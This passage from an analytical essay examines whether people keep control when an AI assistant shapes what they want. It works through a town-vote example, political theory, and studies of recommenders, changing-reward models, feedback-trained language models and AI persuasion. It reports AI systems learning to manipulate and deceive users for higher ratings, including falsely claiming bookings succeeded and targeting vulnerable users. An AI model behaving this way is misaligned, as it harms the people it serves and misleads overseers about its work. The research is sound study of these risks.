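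The problem is worse if the AI has another aim. Heitzig and Potham mention that a designer could use long-term human power as a constraint on a system that optimises something else. Suppose the assistant's makers earn a commission on ponds, and the only rule they give the assistant is not to reduce anyone's power. The assistant can then talk the resident into a pond to earn them the commission, and the constraint doesn't prevent this because it doesn't reduce her power.

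Some kinds of influence would increase measured power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if that helped them coordinate. They suggest a penalty for causing false beliefs, but it doesn't cover changing what people want. They also expect the AI to disable a button that would destroy it, unless it thought people were very unlikely to press the button, because they would permanently lose its help. An AI that could persuade people not to want to press the button would then have a reason to do so, because people would keep both its help and the extra power that comes with a working button.

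A designer could add a penalty for changing what people want, but the AI would then have to track their actual goals, and these measures were meant to avoid that. In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham propose a compromise in which the AI weights each possible goal by its current estimate of how likely the person is to have it. This version could register the resident's change of mind, but it would also reward the assistant for causing it. Because the patch has a 50% chance of success and the pond is certain to succeed, the score rises as soon as the assistant is confident that she wants a pond.

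## Control when another agent shapes what people want

Under Ingham's definition and most of the formal measures, people's control over an outcome doesn't depend on where their wants came from. Schumpeter, by contrast, thought that people don't rule if someone else manufactured their will, even when the government does exactly what they want.

### Schumpeter and the manufactured will

Schumpeter (2006), in *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, a chapter reprinted from a 1942 book, sets two conditions for treating the will of the people as a political force. Citizens must have definite views rather than vague impulses attached to slogans, and they must reach those views for themselves, without pressure groups or propaganda imposing them. Ingham used the indifferent autocrat to reply to the first condition. An AI assistant might break the second.

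Schumpeter thinks that political groups manufacture opinion in the same way that advertisers create demand, through repetition and pleasant associations. But customers can try a product, so a picture of a pretty girl won't keep up the sales of a bad cigarette for long. Voters can't easily experiment with most large political decisions, so groups with something to gain can shape the popular will and, within wide limits, create it. The will of the people is then "the product and not the motive power of the political process". Persuaders can do this even with correct information by presenting it selectively, which Schumpeter describes as an attempt to lie by speaking the truth.

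He is less pessimistic about local matters. A grocer or a workman can have a sensible view on street cleaning, and people's wishes about their own township are often fairly definite. The residents should therefore be harder to manipulate over an empty site than over foreign policy. But they can't try the flats for a year and then reject them, so they lack the smoker's protection.

Schumpeter's argument depends on distinguishing a genuine will from a manufactured one, which he concedes in a footnote is hard to do, since genuine wants also result from past influences, including propaganda. He relies on common sense, and on treating wants as genuine if they exist at a given moment independently of attempts to manufacture them. By that standard, a resident who has loved parks since a school campaign thirty years ago has a genuine want, while a neighbour whom the assistant won over last month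 may not. It isn't obvious why the thirty years should make a difference.

### The adviser who can talk the autocrat into anything

Ingham reconstructs Schumpeter's reasoning as an argument with three premises:

1. The people don't control policy if elites can manipulate their collective will about it.
2. If elites can manipulate the opinions of individual citizens, they can manipulate the collective will.
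3. Elites can manipulate the opinions of individual citizens.

It follows that the people don't control policy. Ingham grants the second and third premises for the sake of argument and rejects the first.

His counterexample is an autocrat who worries that high unemployment would threaten his regime. Before choosing a policy, he asks an adviser how it would affect jobs. The adviser is so persuasive that he can convince the autocrat of any answer, true or false, and can therefore decide whether the autocrat wants the policy. Even so, the policy goes ahead if and only if the autocrat wants it. Ingham's definition requires nothing more, so it is met regardless of where the autocrat's will came from.

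Ingham adds that the adviser tries to influence the autocrat only because the autocrat has control. If someone else decided the policy, the adviser would try to influence that person instead. Similarly, a company that wanted a park on the site would have reason to persuade the residents only if their votes decided what the council built.

Ingham also uses Schumpeter's comparison with advertising to support the opposite conclusion. Advertisers sometimes manipulate what a consumer buys, but nobody doubts that the consumer controls how he spends his income. Taking that control away would make a real difference to his life, and so would taking the vote away from citizens whom politicians can manipulate. This is a good reason to think that the residents still have something valuable. It doesn't show that they have everything they might have wanted from control, and he doesn't claim that it does.

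### What the naive investor loses

If manipulation leaves control over policy intact, it must be troubling for some other reason. Ingham suggests that it can destroy people's control over the things that policy affects. He imagines an investor who knows nothing about finance. A self-serving adviser talks him into bad investments. The investor still controls his portfolio, since his money goes wherever he decides, but he has lost control over when he can retire. Similarly, when elites mislead the public about economic policy, the public can keep control over the policy but lose control over unemployment or inflation.

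This explains what is wrong in one version of the town's case, where the residents want low rents and the assistant falsely convinces them that the flats wouldn't reduce rents. The residents still control what the council builds, but they have lost control over rents, which they care about more.

However, the explanation depends on the autocrat and the investor having false beliefs. Both keep their original aims, and their advisers mislead them about how to achieve those aims. Suppose instead that the investor's adviser gives him excellent financial advice and, over several years, persuades him to want to retire at seventy instead of sixty. The investor controls his portfolio. He also controls when he retires, because he could afford to stop at sixty if he still wanted to. Ingham's distinction doesn't identify anything he has lost. It works only if the adviser has not changed some further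 want, such as the wish for early retirement or cheap rents.

### Controlling policy through someone else

Ingham then gives the adviser more power, so that for any policy, if the adviser wanted the autocrat to want it, the autocrat would. The adviser now controls the autocrat's will in the same sense that the autocrat controls policy. Ingham concludes that the adviser controls policy too, "not with but through the autocrat". He compares this to a chain of cause and effect, in which the autocrat's will is an effect of the adviser's will and a cause of the policy. Aristotle described something similar in democracies where the people had supreme power over everything and demagogues had supreme power over the people's opinions.

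Even if residents control what the council builds and an assistant controls what the residents want, the assistant may not control what the council builds. Suppose the council would normally build whatever the majority wanted, and the assistant could produce any majority, but the council would refuse to act on a vote if it found that the assistant had manufactured it. The assistant would control what the council built only if the council obeyed the majority even when the assistant had produced it. A council could protect the town by refusing to act on such votes, but then the residents wouldn't get what they had voted for.

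Ingham accepts that an unbroken chain would be bad for democracy. He allows that popular rule may require more than popular control, and he considers this condition:

*The people rule only if they control policy and no other agent, or group of agents, controls their will about policy.*

On this view, the autocrat has control but doesn't rule. He is the unwitting agent of the adviser, who is the real ruler. Likewise, if elites control what the people want, the people may control policy without ruling. Schumpeter's conclusion would then be right, although not for the reason in the original argument.

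### Influence over opinion and elite domination

Whether Schumpeter's conclusion holds for real democracies depends on whether elites actually control the popular will. Observers in the 1930s and 1940s feared that radio, film and mass newspapers would make this possible. Early surveys eased that fear by finding fairly small effects, as Zaller (1992) recounts in *The question of elite domination of public opinion*. But Zaller's own research found that when elites agree on what should be done, the public tends to see events their way, especially the most attentive citizens.

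Ingham argues that findings like these show influence rather than control. Voters may treat their party's position as a signal. A conservative who hears that the conservative party supports a bill has some reason to think the bill is conservative, so it is rational for her to become more open to it. This leaves room for a little manipulation. In one American survey experiment, more Republicans said they supported expanding Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, after reading a made-up claim that their party did. But if the party endorsed an enormous expansion of welfare, many supporters would conclude that its positions were no longer a good guide. A party that can change its supporters' views only slightly doesn't control their will. Ingham also expects competition between parties to stop elites as a class from gaining that control.

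Opinions that elites have shaped may not affect votes much either. Zaller later discussed research by Lenz, which found that presidents and candidates can persuade their supporters on major issues, but that supporters give those opinions little weight when they vote. The town has less of this protection because residents vote directly on the site. They may also find it harder to notice when the assistant has become a bad guide, because a party takes its positions in public, whereas an assistant could give each resident a different argument in private and nobody would see the overall pattern.

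Zaller defines elite domination differently. He proposes that elites dominate public opinion when they lead citizens to views that those citizens would reject if they knew the best facts and arguments available. Ingham objects that, under this definition, elites could have the power to make citizens believe anything and still not dominate public opinion, as long as they chose to give citizens exactly the opinions those citizens would have reached with the best information. Ingham finds this implausible, for much the same reason that republicans distrust a kindly ruler.

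The objection is convincing if "domination" is meant to describe a power. But Zaller's definition is more useful for describing harm, because it covers a persuader who misleads people once without having general control over them. It is less useful when the persuader changes what people care about. A resident who no longer cares about rents might still support the park after studying every available fact about it, so on Zaller's definition nobody has dominated her opinion.

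### The town in numbers

Ingham's conditionals are either true or false, but councils and persuaders sometimes fail. Suppose the council enacts the majority's wish 95% of the time and otherwise builds the other plan, perhaps because of a legal challenge. The assistant's "wish" is the plan it steers residents towards, whoever or whatever set that aim. The assistant produces a majority for that plan 80% of the time, whichever plan it is, and the council is equally reliable whether or not the assistant succeeds.

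The council can enact the assistant's plan in two ways. Either the assistant gets the majority it wants and the council follows it, which happens 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% of the time, or the assistant fails to get that majority and the council enacts the plan anyway, which happens 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% of the time. In total, the council enacts the assistant's plan 77% of the time.

The residents' measured control is still 95%, because the council would follow them just as reliably whichever plan they wanted. It would be the same if the assistant were useless or irresistible:

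| Assistant gets the majority it wants | Council enacts the majority's wish | Council enacts the assistant's wish |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 50% |
| 80% | 95% | 77% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% |

The first row shows what an assistant with no influence would average across the two plans. In the last row, the assistant has the same control over the site as the residents do. The second and third columns can add up to more than 100% because the assistant exercises its control through the residents' control instead of competing with them for a share.

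The assistant has control because it would get its way 77% of the time with either plan. The same success rate wouldn't show control if the assistant always favoured parks in a town that loved parks. If the assistant switched its aim from the flats to the park, the chance of a park would rise from 23% to 77%, or by 54 percentage points. If the majority changed its mind in the same way, the chance would rise from 5% to 95%, or by 90 points. The assistant's switch would raise the chance that the majority wants a park by 60 points, from 20% to 80%, and 60% of 90 is 54.

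So the assistant also has more power when the council follows the majority more often. A council that followed the majority 70% of the time would enact the assistant's wish 62% of the time, while one that always followed the majority would enact it 80% of the time. A reform that made the council more responsive to voters would therefore also give more power to anyone who could persuade them.

Anyone who takes the residents' preferences as given would see only the middle column of the table. Social choice theory, the formal study of how to combine many people's preferences, normally makes this assumption. Elster (1986) describes the theory as treating preferences as fixed throughout the political process.

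### Self-ratifying control

An inspector who compared the residents' votes with what the council built would rate the town highly. But in some cases the two would match only because the assistant had changed what the residents wanted. **Self-ratifying control** is an arrangement that passes the test of giving people what they want because it produced those wants.

The arrangement here is the whole process for deciding about the site, including the assistant, the ballot and the council. Only some of its successes are self-ratifying. If the residents would have chosen the flats but the assistant persuaded them to choose the park, the result matches what they want only because of the assistant's influence. If they would have chosen the park anyway, the assistant didn't produce the want that the park satisfies.

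Political scientists described this pattern long before AI assistants existed. In a 2000 interview, published by Social Science Works as *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*, Lindblom calls it "circularity". The public is supposed to control the elite, but the elite largely shapes the preferences the public would use to control it. He doesn't think this takes a conspiracy, since the elites come to believe their own message.

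According to an article in National Review, Jacobs and Shapiro argue that politicians use polls to "simulate responsiveness". The politicians find out how to move public opinion towards policies they have already chosen, and then appear to be doing what the public wants. Under Ingham's definition, the public lacks control if the politicians would have enacted the same policies whatever the public wanted. The town is a harder case because the council really would have built the flats. Self-ratifying control can therefore pass both Ingham's test and the simpler test of whether people got what they wanted.

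### Does control need independent wants?

Ingham's answer is no, at least for control over policy. But people usually want control over a powerful agent so that they can hold it to a standard it didn't set. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made a similar point about consumer goods in *The Dependence Effect*. He imagined a man whom demons attack each morning, filling him with a passion for silk shirts or orange squash. Finding him the goods would make sense, unless he had cultivated the demons himself. In that case, he might do better with fewer demons. *The Dependence Effect* concludes that the case for satisfying people's wants fails if the process of satisfying them also creates them.

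In the town, the 95% figure shows that the council is obedient. It is much weaker evidence that the arrangement serves the residents, because the assistant helped set the standard. Ingham can fairly reply that the residents would be worse off without a vote. But if humans can be in control even when an assistant decides how everyone votes, then human control isn't very reassuring.

Schumpeter thought control requires independent wants, and Chin and colleagues lean the same way when they make the setting of goals part of control. But nobody's wants are independent of everything else, so if control required that, nobody would ever have had control over anything. In a 1961 article criticising Galbraith, which the Mises Institute (2025) has reprinted, the economist Friedrich Hayek agreed that people wouldn't want most of the comforts of civilisation if left to themselves, but denied that this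 made those wants unimportant.

A narrower requirement avoids this problem. People's wants might only need to be independent of the agent they are meant to direct. A resident could then get her love of parks from her parents or a novel, but not from an AI system that is supposed to carry out her wishes. This requirement fits a system that both advises people and acts for them. It fits the town less well, because the residents' votes direct the council, not the assistant. To cover the town, the requirement would have to make residents' wants independent of anyone who can control the council by controlling the vote, which brings it close to Ingham's condition for popular rule.

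The third possible answer is that people still have control but don't rule. This fits the last row of the table well. The residents have real power over the council, which is why the assistant shapes what they want, but the assistant decides how they use that power. The 80% case is less clear, because Ingham says that "dominating" control over people's will is incompatible with popular rule but limited and occasional manipulation is not, and he doesn't say how much manipulation would be too much.

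This answer also has a gap, because it applies only if some other agent controls what people want. Suppose the assistant's makers accidentally trained it to favour parks. It always produces a majority for the park and could never produce one for the flats, and nobody chose this or could redirect it. Then no agent controls the residents' will, because controlling it would require the ability to make them want either plan. The residents therefore rule by Ingham's condition. Yet the town was always going to get a park, whatever the residents would have thought without the assistant. Perhaps nobody else rules them, just as nobody rules a town whose traditions make it fond of parks. But the residents have no more say over the site than if the makers had planned this outcome.

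In *Democracy Before, In, and After Schumpeter*, Pettit accepts that people's preferences are too manipulable for mass democracy to carry out a common will. He suggests that popular control can come instead from constitutional limits and people's power to contest decisions, neither of which depends on finding a hidden ruler. The town could, for example, let any resident demand an independent check on how the assistant discusses the site, which might uncover accidental as well as deliberate bias. But the assistant may already have made residents happy with the park, so they may not ask for a check.

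## Why systems trained to satisfy people may change what satisfies them

Self-ratifying control can arise without anyone planning it. Developers commonly train an AI system by scoring its actions and adjusting it so that high-scoring actions become more likely. If the score measures how satisfied people are, the system has an influence incentive, like the assistant that did better by talking the resident out of her vegetable patch. Training can then strengthen behaviour that changes what people want.

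Suppose the makers of the town's assistant train it on the ratings that residents give after each conversation. Residents who want the flats get into long arguments about building heights and parking, and they rate these conversations badly. Residents who want the park are easier to please. Versions of the assistant that happen to leave people a little fonder of parks get slightly better ratings, so training favours them. Eventually the assistant produces a majority for the park, the council builds it, and residents give the assistant excellent ratings.

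### Making people easier to predict

A similar problem arises in systems that only make predictions. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a recommender whose developers measure how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting more accurately or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. They call the second effect auto-induced distributional shift, meaning that an algorithm's behaviour changes the data it later receives.

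A system can change its own data without changing anyone's mind. A news feed full of inflammatory stories may drive moderate readers away, leaving an audience that is easier to predict. The stories can also change what individual readers are interested in. Such changes are not always bad. A collision alarm changes its own data every time a driver brakes and avoids the predicted crash, and preventing crashes is the alarm's purpose.

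Whether a system exploits such an opportunity depends on how its developers train it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the learning method wouldn't respond to it, perhaps because each update considers only immediate results. They built a simple test in which a program predicts two numbers that each average zero, so the right prediction for both is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other varies less in future, which makes it easier to predict.

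Ordinary training passed this test. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained several copies of the program side by side and periodically replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. The outer loop compared results over a longer period, so it could favour programs that had made their own future easier. Many runs then failed the test, even though the researchers hadn't changed what counted as a good prediction. In a simulated news feed, the same outer loop produced earlier, faster and larger drift in users' interests. The simulation made some drift inevitable, so this result shows that a training method can speed up drift, but not how much drift real news feeds cause.

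Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit later from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated news feed. A developer who relies on an incentive staying hidden could therefore expose it by making a seemingly routine technical improvement.

### Predictions that make themselves true

A prediction can be accurate because it changed what people did, so accuracy alone doesn't show that a system has understood people and left them as they were. Suppose the town has 100 voters: 35 always vote for the park, 35 always vote for the flats, and 30 support whichever plan the assistant says will win. If the assistant predicts 65 votes for either plan, that plan gets 65 votes, so the prediction is accurate but also decides the vote.

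Both predictions have a property that Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call performative stability. A model θ* is performatively stable if

θ* minimises Risk(θ, D(θ*)) over all models θ

D(θ*) is the data that people produce once the model θ* is in use, and Risk is a model's average error on that data. No other model has a lower Risk on D(θ*), so none would have made better predictions about the world that θ* helped to create. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) compares this to an echo chamber, where nothing we hear challenges what we believe.

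A stable model can have a larger error than another model would have had, because the other model might have created a world that was easier to predict. A model is performatively optimal if it has the smallest error after accounting for its own effects. Suppose predicting a win for the park always produced exactly 65 votes for it, while predicting a win for the flats produced between 60 and 70 votes for them, averaging 65. Both predictions could be stable, but only the one for the park would be optimal. By this standard, the better prediction is the one that makes the voters more predictable, regardless of which outcome they would have preferred.

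Regular retraining can lead to stability even if no one aims for it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any algorithm converges to performative stability if it keeps learning as new data arrives and its average error approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The setting includes recommenders that learn from data their earlier versions influenced.

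An inspector may also be unable to detect the problem by comparing predictions with outcomes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes how to find predictors that shape the data but whose predictions are "computationally indistinguishable" from what happens, meaning that no test within a given limit on computing power can tell the predictions from the outcomes. To learn whether the assistant had influenced the vote, the inspector would need to know what residents would have done after a different prediction.

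### A model in which preferences can change

Unlike prediction error, satisfaction has to be judged by somebody's standards. If a person's standards change, a designer has to choose which ones to use. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her some fast food, so the assistant can't follow both instructions.

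To study such cases, they extend the Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that acts step by step and collects a reward at each step. The usual version has one fixed reward function, which says how good each step is. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, has five parts, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of possible states of the world.
- Θ (theta) is the set of cognitive states the person could be in.
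- A is the set of actions the AI can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to state θ′, if they start in s and θ and the AI takes action a.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is how someone in cognitive state θ would score that step.

The AI can influence the person through T, because its action can affect the person's next cognitive state, θ. This state includes anything that affects how the person judges a step, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. The definition is this broad because current methods for learning what people want can't reliably separate preferences from beliefs and moods. As a result, a change in θ might only mean that the person has learned a new fact.

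A DR-MDP is "normatively ambiguous" if no single way of behaving would be best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach. In the paper's main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. If it does nothing, he returns to his original state. He scores each step as follows:

| Bob's state at the time | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
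|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Bob's original standards imply that the AI should never show him conspiracy theories, while his changed standards imply that it always should. No behaviour satisfies both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

One apparently natural solution is to judge each step by the standards Bob has at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward objective. Over H steps, it is

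U_RT = Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), for t = 0 to H − 1

Here θt is Bob's cognitive state at step t. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories at every step, the first step scores −100 because he is still in his original state, and each later step scores 100. The total over H steps is −100 + 100(H − 1), compared with 10H if the AI leaves him alone.

| Steps | Real-time score for doing nothing | Real-time score for constant influence | Constant influence by Bob's original standards |
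|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | −1,000 |

Over three or more steps, the AI gets a higher score by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues think that recommenders trained with reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time implicitly use this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time. Such a recommender could change what Bob wants without any engineer deciding that it should.

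A defender of real-time reward could say that if these numbers are right, Bob is better off. The authors reply that this assumes we can add up a person's scores over time and compare scores from different versions of him. It also wouldn't help to let the original Bob score his objection at −10,000 instead of −100, because the conspiracy theorist could raise his own scores in response, and this could go on indefinitely.

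The same numbers also fit a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but after exercising she is glad of them and wants more. Many people would approve of the nudges and still object to what happened to Bob. But the two cases are mathematically identical, so a rule that uses only the numbers would have to treat them the same way. To tell them apart, a designer needs a view about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

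### Sticking to the original preferences

A designer might try to remove the temptation by scoring every step according to the person's initial standards, so that the AI gains nothing from a new set of standards as such. This is the initial reward objective:

U_IR = Σ R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), for t = 0 to H − 1

Bob is protected if the designers learn his standards while he is in his original state. But if they learn them after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the AI will show him conspiracy theories at every step. If he loses interest, it will try to revive that interest, even though he now objects. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because the AI may have kept him in a state where he gives the same answer.

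Their more everyday example is Charlie, who talks to a therapy chatbot. The designers learn his preferences while he approves of some unhealthy patterns of thinking, then train the chatbot to satisfy those preferences. The chatbot may encourage these patterns, even though he would otherwise have come to question them. Similarly, an assistant that held the town's residents to the opinions they had when they signed up could stop them from changing their minds about the flats, even if they had good reasons to.

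An AI that optimizes initial reward, judging outcomes by the preferences a person started with, can also have a reason to change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but doesn't pursue it. By his initial standards, the AI should push him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him because it counts only his old ambition. Initial reward is one of eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare, and they find problems with all of them.

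Another possibility is to limit how far ahead the system looks. An AI that planned only one or two steps ahead would leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues study simplified cases in which a person can change only once and can't change back. They prove that a long enough horizon makes influence optimal under real-time reward in these cases, provided that the changed person can be more satisfied on average in the long run. But looking further ahead sometimes reduces influence. Clickbait gets more clicks today but loses readers' trust later, so only a system with a short horizon favours it. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

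### Whether serving people's intentions erodes their agency

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) make a much broader claim in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. An intent-aligned system acts in line with what people intend, which many researchers treat as the aim of AI safety. Mitelut and colleagues argue that such systems will converge on changing people's intentions and reducing their agency, meaning their power to control present and future social, political and economic goals. They think this would happen by design, without any AI seeking power for itself.

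Mitelut and colleagues start from the observation that intentions have causes. Safety researchers' diagrams often omit these causes, showing human judgement affecting the AI but nothing affecting human judgement. Biology, society and the AI itself all help shape that judgement, so a system that gets credit for fulfilling intentions can gain by producing intentions that are easier to fulfil. In one illustration, an AI helping someone choose what to do keeps removing options until the person nearly always chooses the same thing. Mitelut and colleagues also doubt that people would notice, since they can still feel in control after they have lost it.

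They support the argument with simulations of truthful, non-coercive AI advisers that learn which actions to recommend. Random biases grew over repeated interactions. When the advisers could affect people's values, they sometimes changed people's goals drastically, even though their influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

This shows that a small, steady push can have a large effect in a simple simulated world. It gives weaker support to the claim that intent-aligned systems in general will converge on eroding agency. For that to happen, some intentions must be easier to satisfy than others, the system must be able to change people's intentions, and training must reinforce shifting them toward the easier ones. Bob's AI has no reason to influence him if it plans only two steps ahead, and in Krueger and colleagues' test, the system trained in the ordinary way did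 not use the opportunity it had.

Mitelut and colleagues propose making the preservation of people's agency a separate goal, with a penalty for reducing it. They also suggest fixed limits on an AI's influence over values, much like the caps in *Constructive Alignment*. However, they think AI systems will increasingly have to judge for themselves how their actions affect people's agency. The town would then depend on the assistant to judge whether its own influence had gone too far.

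### Training language models on user feedback

Language models can learn to exploit the people who rate them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down. They trained the model on both groups and repeated the process.

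The experiment used about 128,000 opening prompts in four kinds of conversation:

| Setting | What the simulated user wanted | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | A ticket or reservation, when the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks |
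| Politics | Agreement with a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers found similar results with Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only some did, and the profiles of these vulnerable users described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving properly with everyone else. In another version, the two groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% with the others. When the profiles differed only in an irrelevant detail,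 with vulnerable users liking red and the others liking blue, the model learned to target the users who liked red.

Selective behaviour like this is hard to detect by testing a sample of ordinary users. When 2% of the users in training were vulnerable, the model's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxic language were no different from before training. But in a town vote, changing the minds of 2% of residents could reverse any result decided by less than four percentage points.

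The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

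These results are strong evidence that training on approval can produce manipulation, but weaker evidence that it changes what people want. Williams and colleagues call what they found "feedback gaming" and contrast it with deeper, more lasting influence, such as a change of preferences or values. In the therapy and politics settings, the model mostly told users what they already wanted to hear. The advice setting is closer to changing what people want, because users started out undecided and the model made them more likely to act. Those who acted had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The researchers built in that good experience and acknowledge that it is unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that training can teach a model to change a user's situation when doing so raises its ratings, but not how often doing so would raise ratings in real life.

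The conversations were also short, with only one or two replies from the model. The researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. They suspect that better methods would make manipulation more effective. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a system would learn to change someone gradually over months, as the town's assistant does.

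Simulated users may be easier to fool than people, or may respond differently. Williams and colleagues didn't use real users because of the cost and the ethical problems of exposing people to a manipulative therapist. They point instead to a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human raters about whether answers were correct. But that study concerned the raters' beliefs about answers, not what they wanted.

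Evidence from systems already in use is thinner still. Carroll and colleagues cite flattering chatbots and clickbait as documented examples of undesirable influence that are consistent with their theory, but other causes could produce the same behaviour. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much of the flattery comes from reinforcement learning and how much comes from the text the model first learned from. Even a chatbot that learned flattery from user ratings may only be exploiting a taste for praise that its users already had. To show that training on satisfaction changes what people want, researchers would need to compare people who used a system trained this way with similar people who used one trained differently.

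## Evidence on AI persuasion in conversation

In most experiments with real people, researchers tell a model to change someone's mind and measure how far the person's view moves. These experiments can't show whether a system trained on approval would try to persuade people unprompted, but they do show how much it could change their minds if it did. The results also bear on whether an AI system could control what people want or only influence it.

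The experiments mostly follow one pattern. A person rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discusses it with a model by text for about ten minutes, and rates it again. Other people, assigned at random, chat with a model about something unrelated. The difference between the two groups' final ratings is the effect of the persuasion.

### How far one conversation moves people

AI models now persuade people better than skilled humans do, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, mostly about ten UK policies. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, raised agreement with a policy by about 14 points. Ordinary online workers raised it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite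 debaters, four of them world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they raised agreement by 9.7 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults and covered many more political issues, 707 in total. The average effect was 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. They also rated 81% of the models' factual claims accurate, but only about 70% in the most persuasive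 conditions.

Changing people's views of candidates can be harder than changing their views of policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had models argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election (2,306 participants) and the 2025 Canadian (1,530) and Polish (2,118) elections. They compared people who heard a model argue for one candidate with people who heard a model argue for the other. On a 100-point scale between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, the two groups of Americans ended up 2.9 points apart. The gap was about 10 points in both Canada and Poland.

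Even the American effect is large for a political campaign. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. About a third of the shift remained after a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai. Nature Asia (2025) quotes their warning that the models spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

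### Beliefs, attitudes and actions

Only some of these results concern what people want. The clearest example of a result about belief alone comes from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. Whether a government sprays chemicals from aeroplanes is a question of fact, so someone who changes their mind about it may still want all the same things.

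At the other extreme, some studies measure actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the debater study's final experiment, people talked to either an AI model or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

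| Outcome | Effect | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | 13.6 points up or 12.1 down | The same people beforehand | Costello and colleagues |
| Agreement with a UK policy | About 14 points | An unrelated chat | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Preference between candidates, US | 2.9 points | AI arguing for the rival | Lin and colleagues |
| Intention to vote for Mark Carney, Canada | 8.4 percentage points | AI arguing for the rival | Lin and colleagues |
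| Signing a petition | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points | An unrelated chat | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Donating from a £1 bonus | 21p (canvassers: 7p) | An unrelated chat | Hackenburg and colleagues |

Policy attitudes are difficult to classify because agreement with a policy is a kind of preference, but it also depends on what people think the policy would do. None of these experiments separates a change in beliefs about a policy's effects from a change in what someone ultimately cares about.

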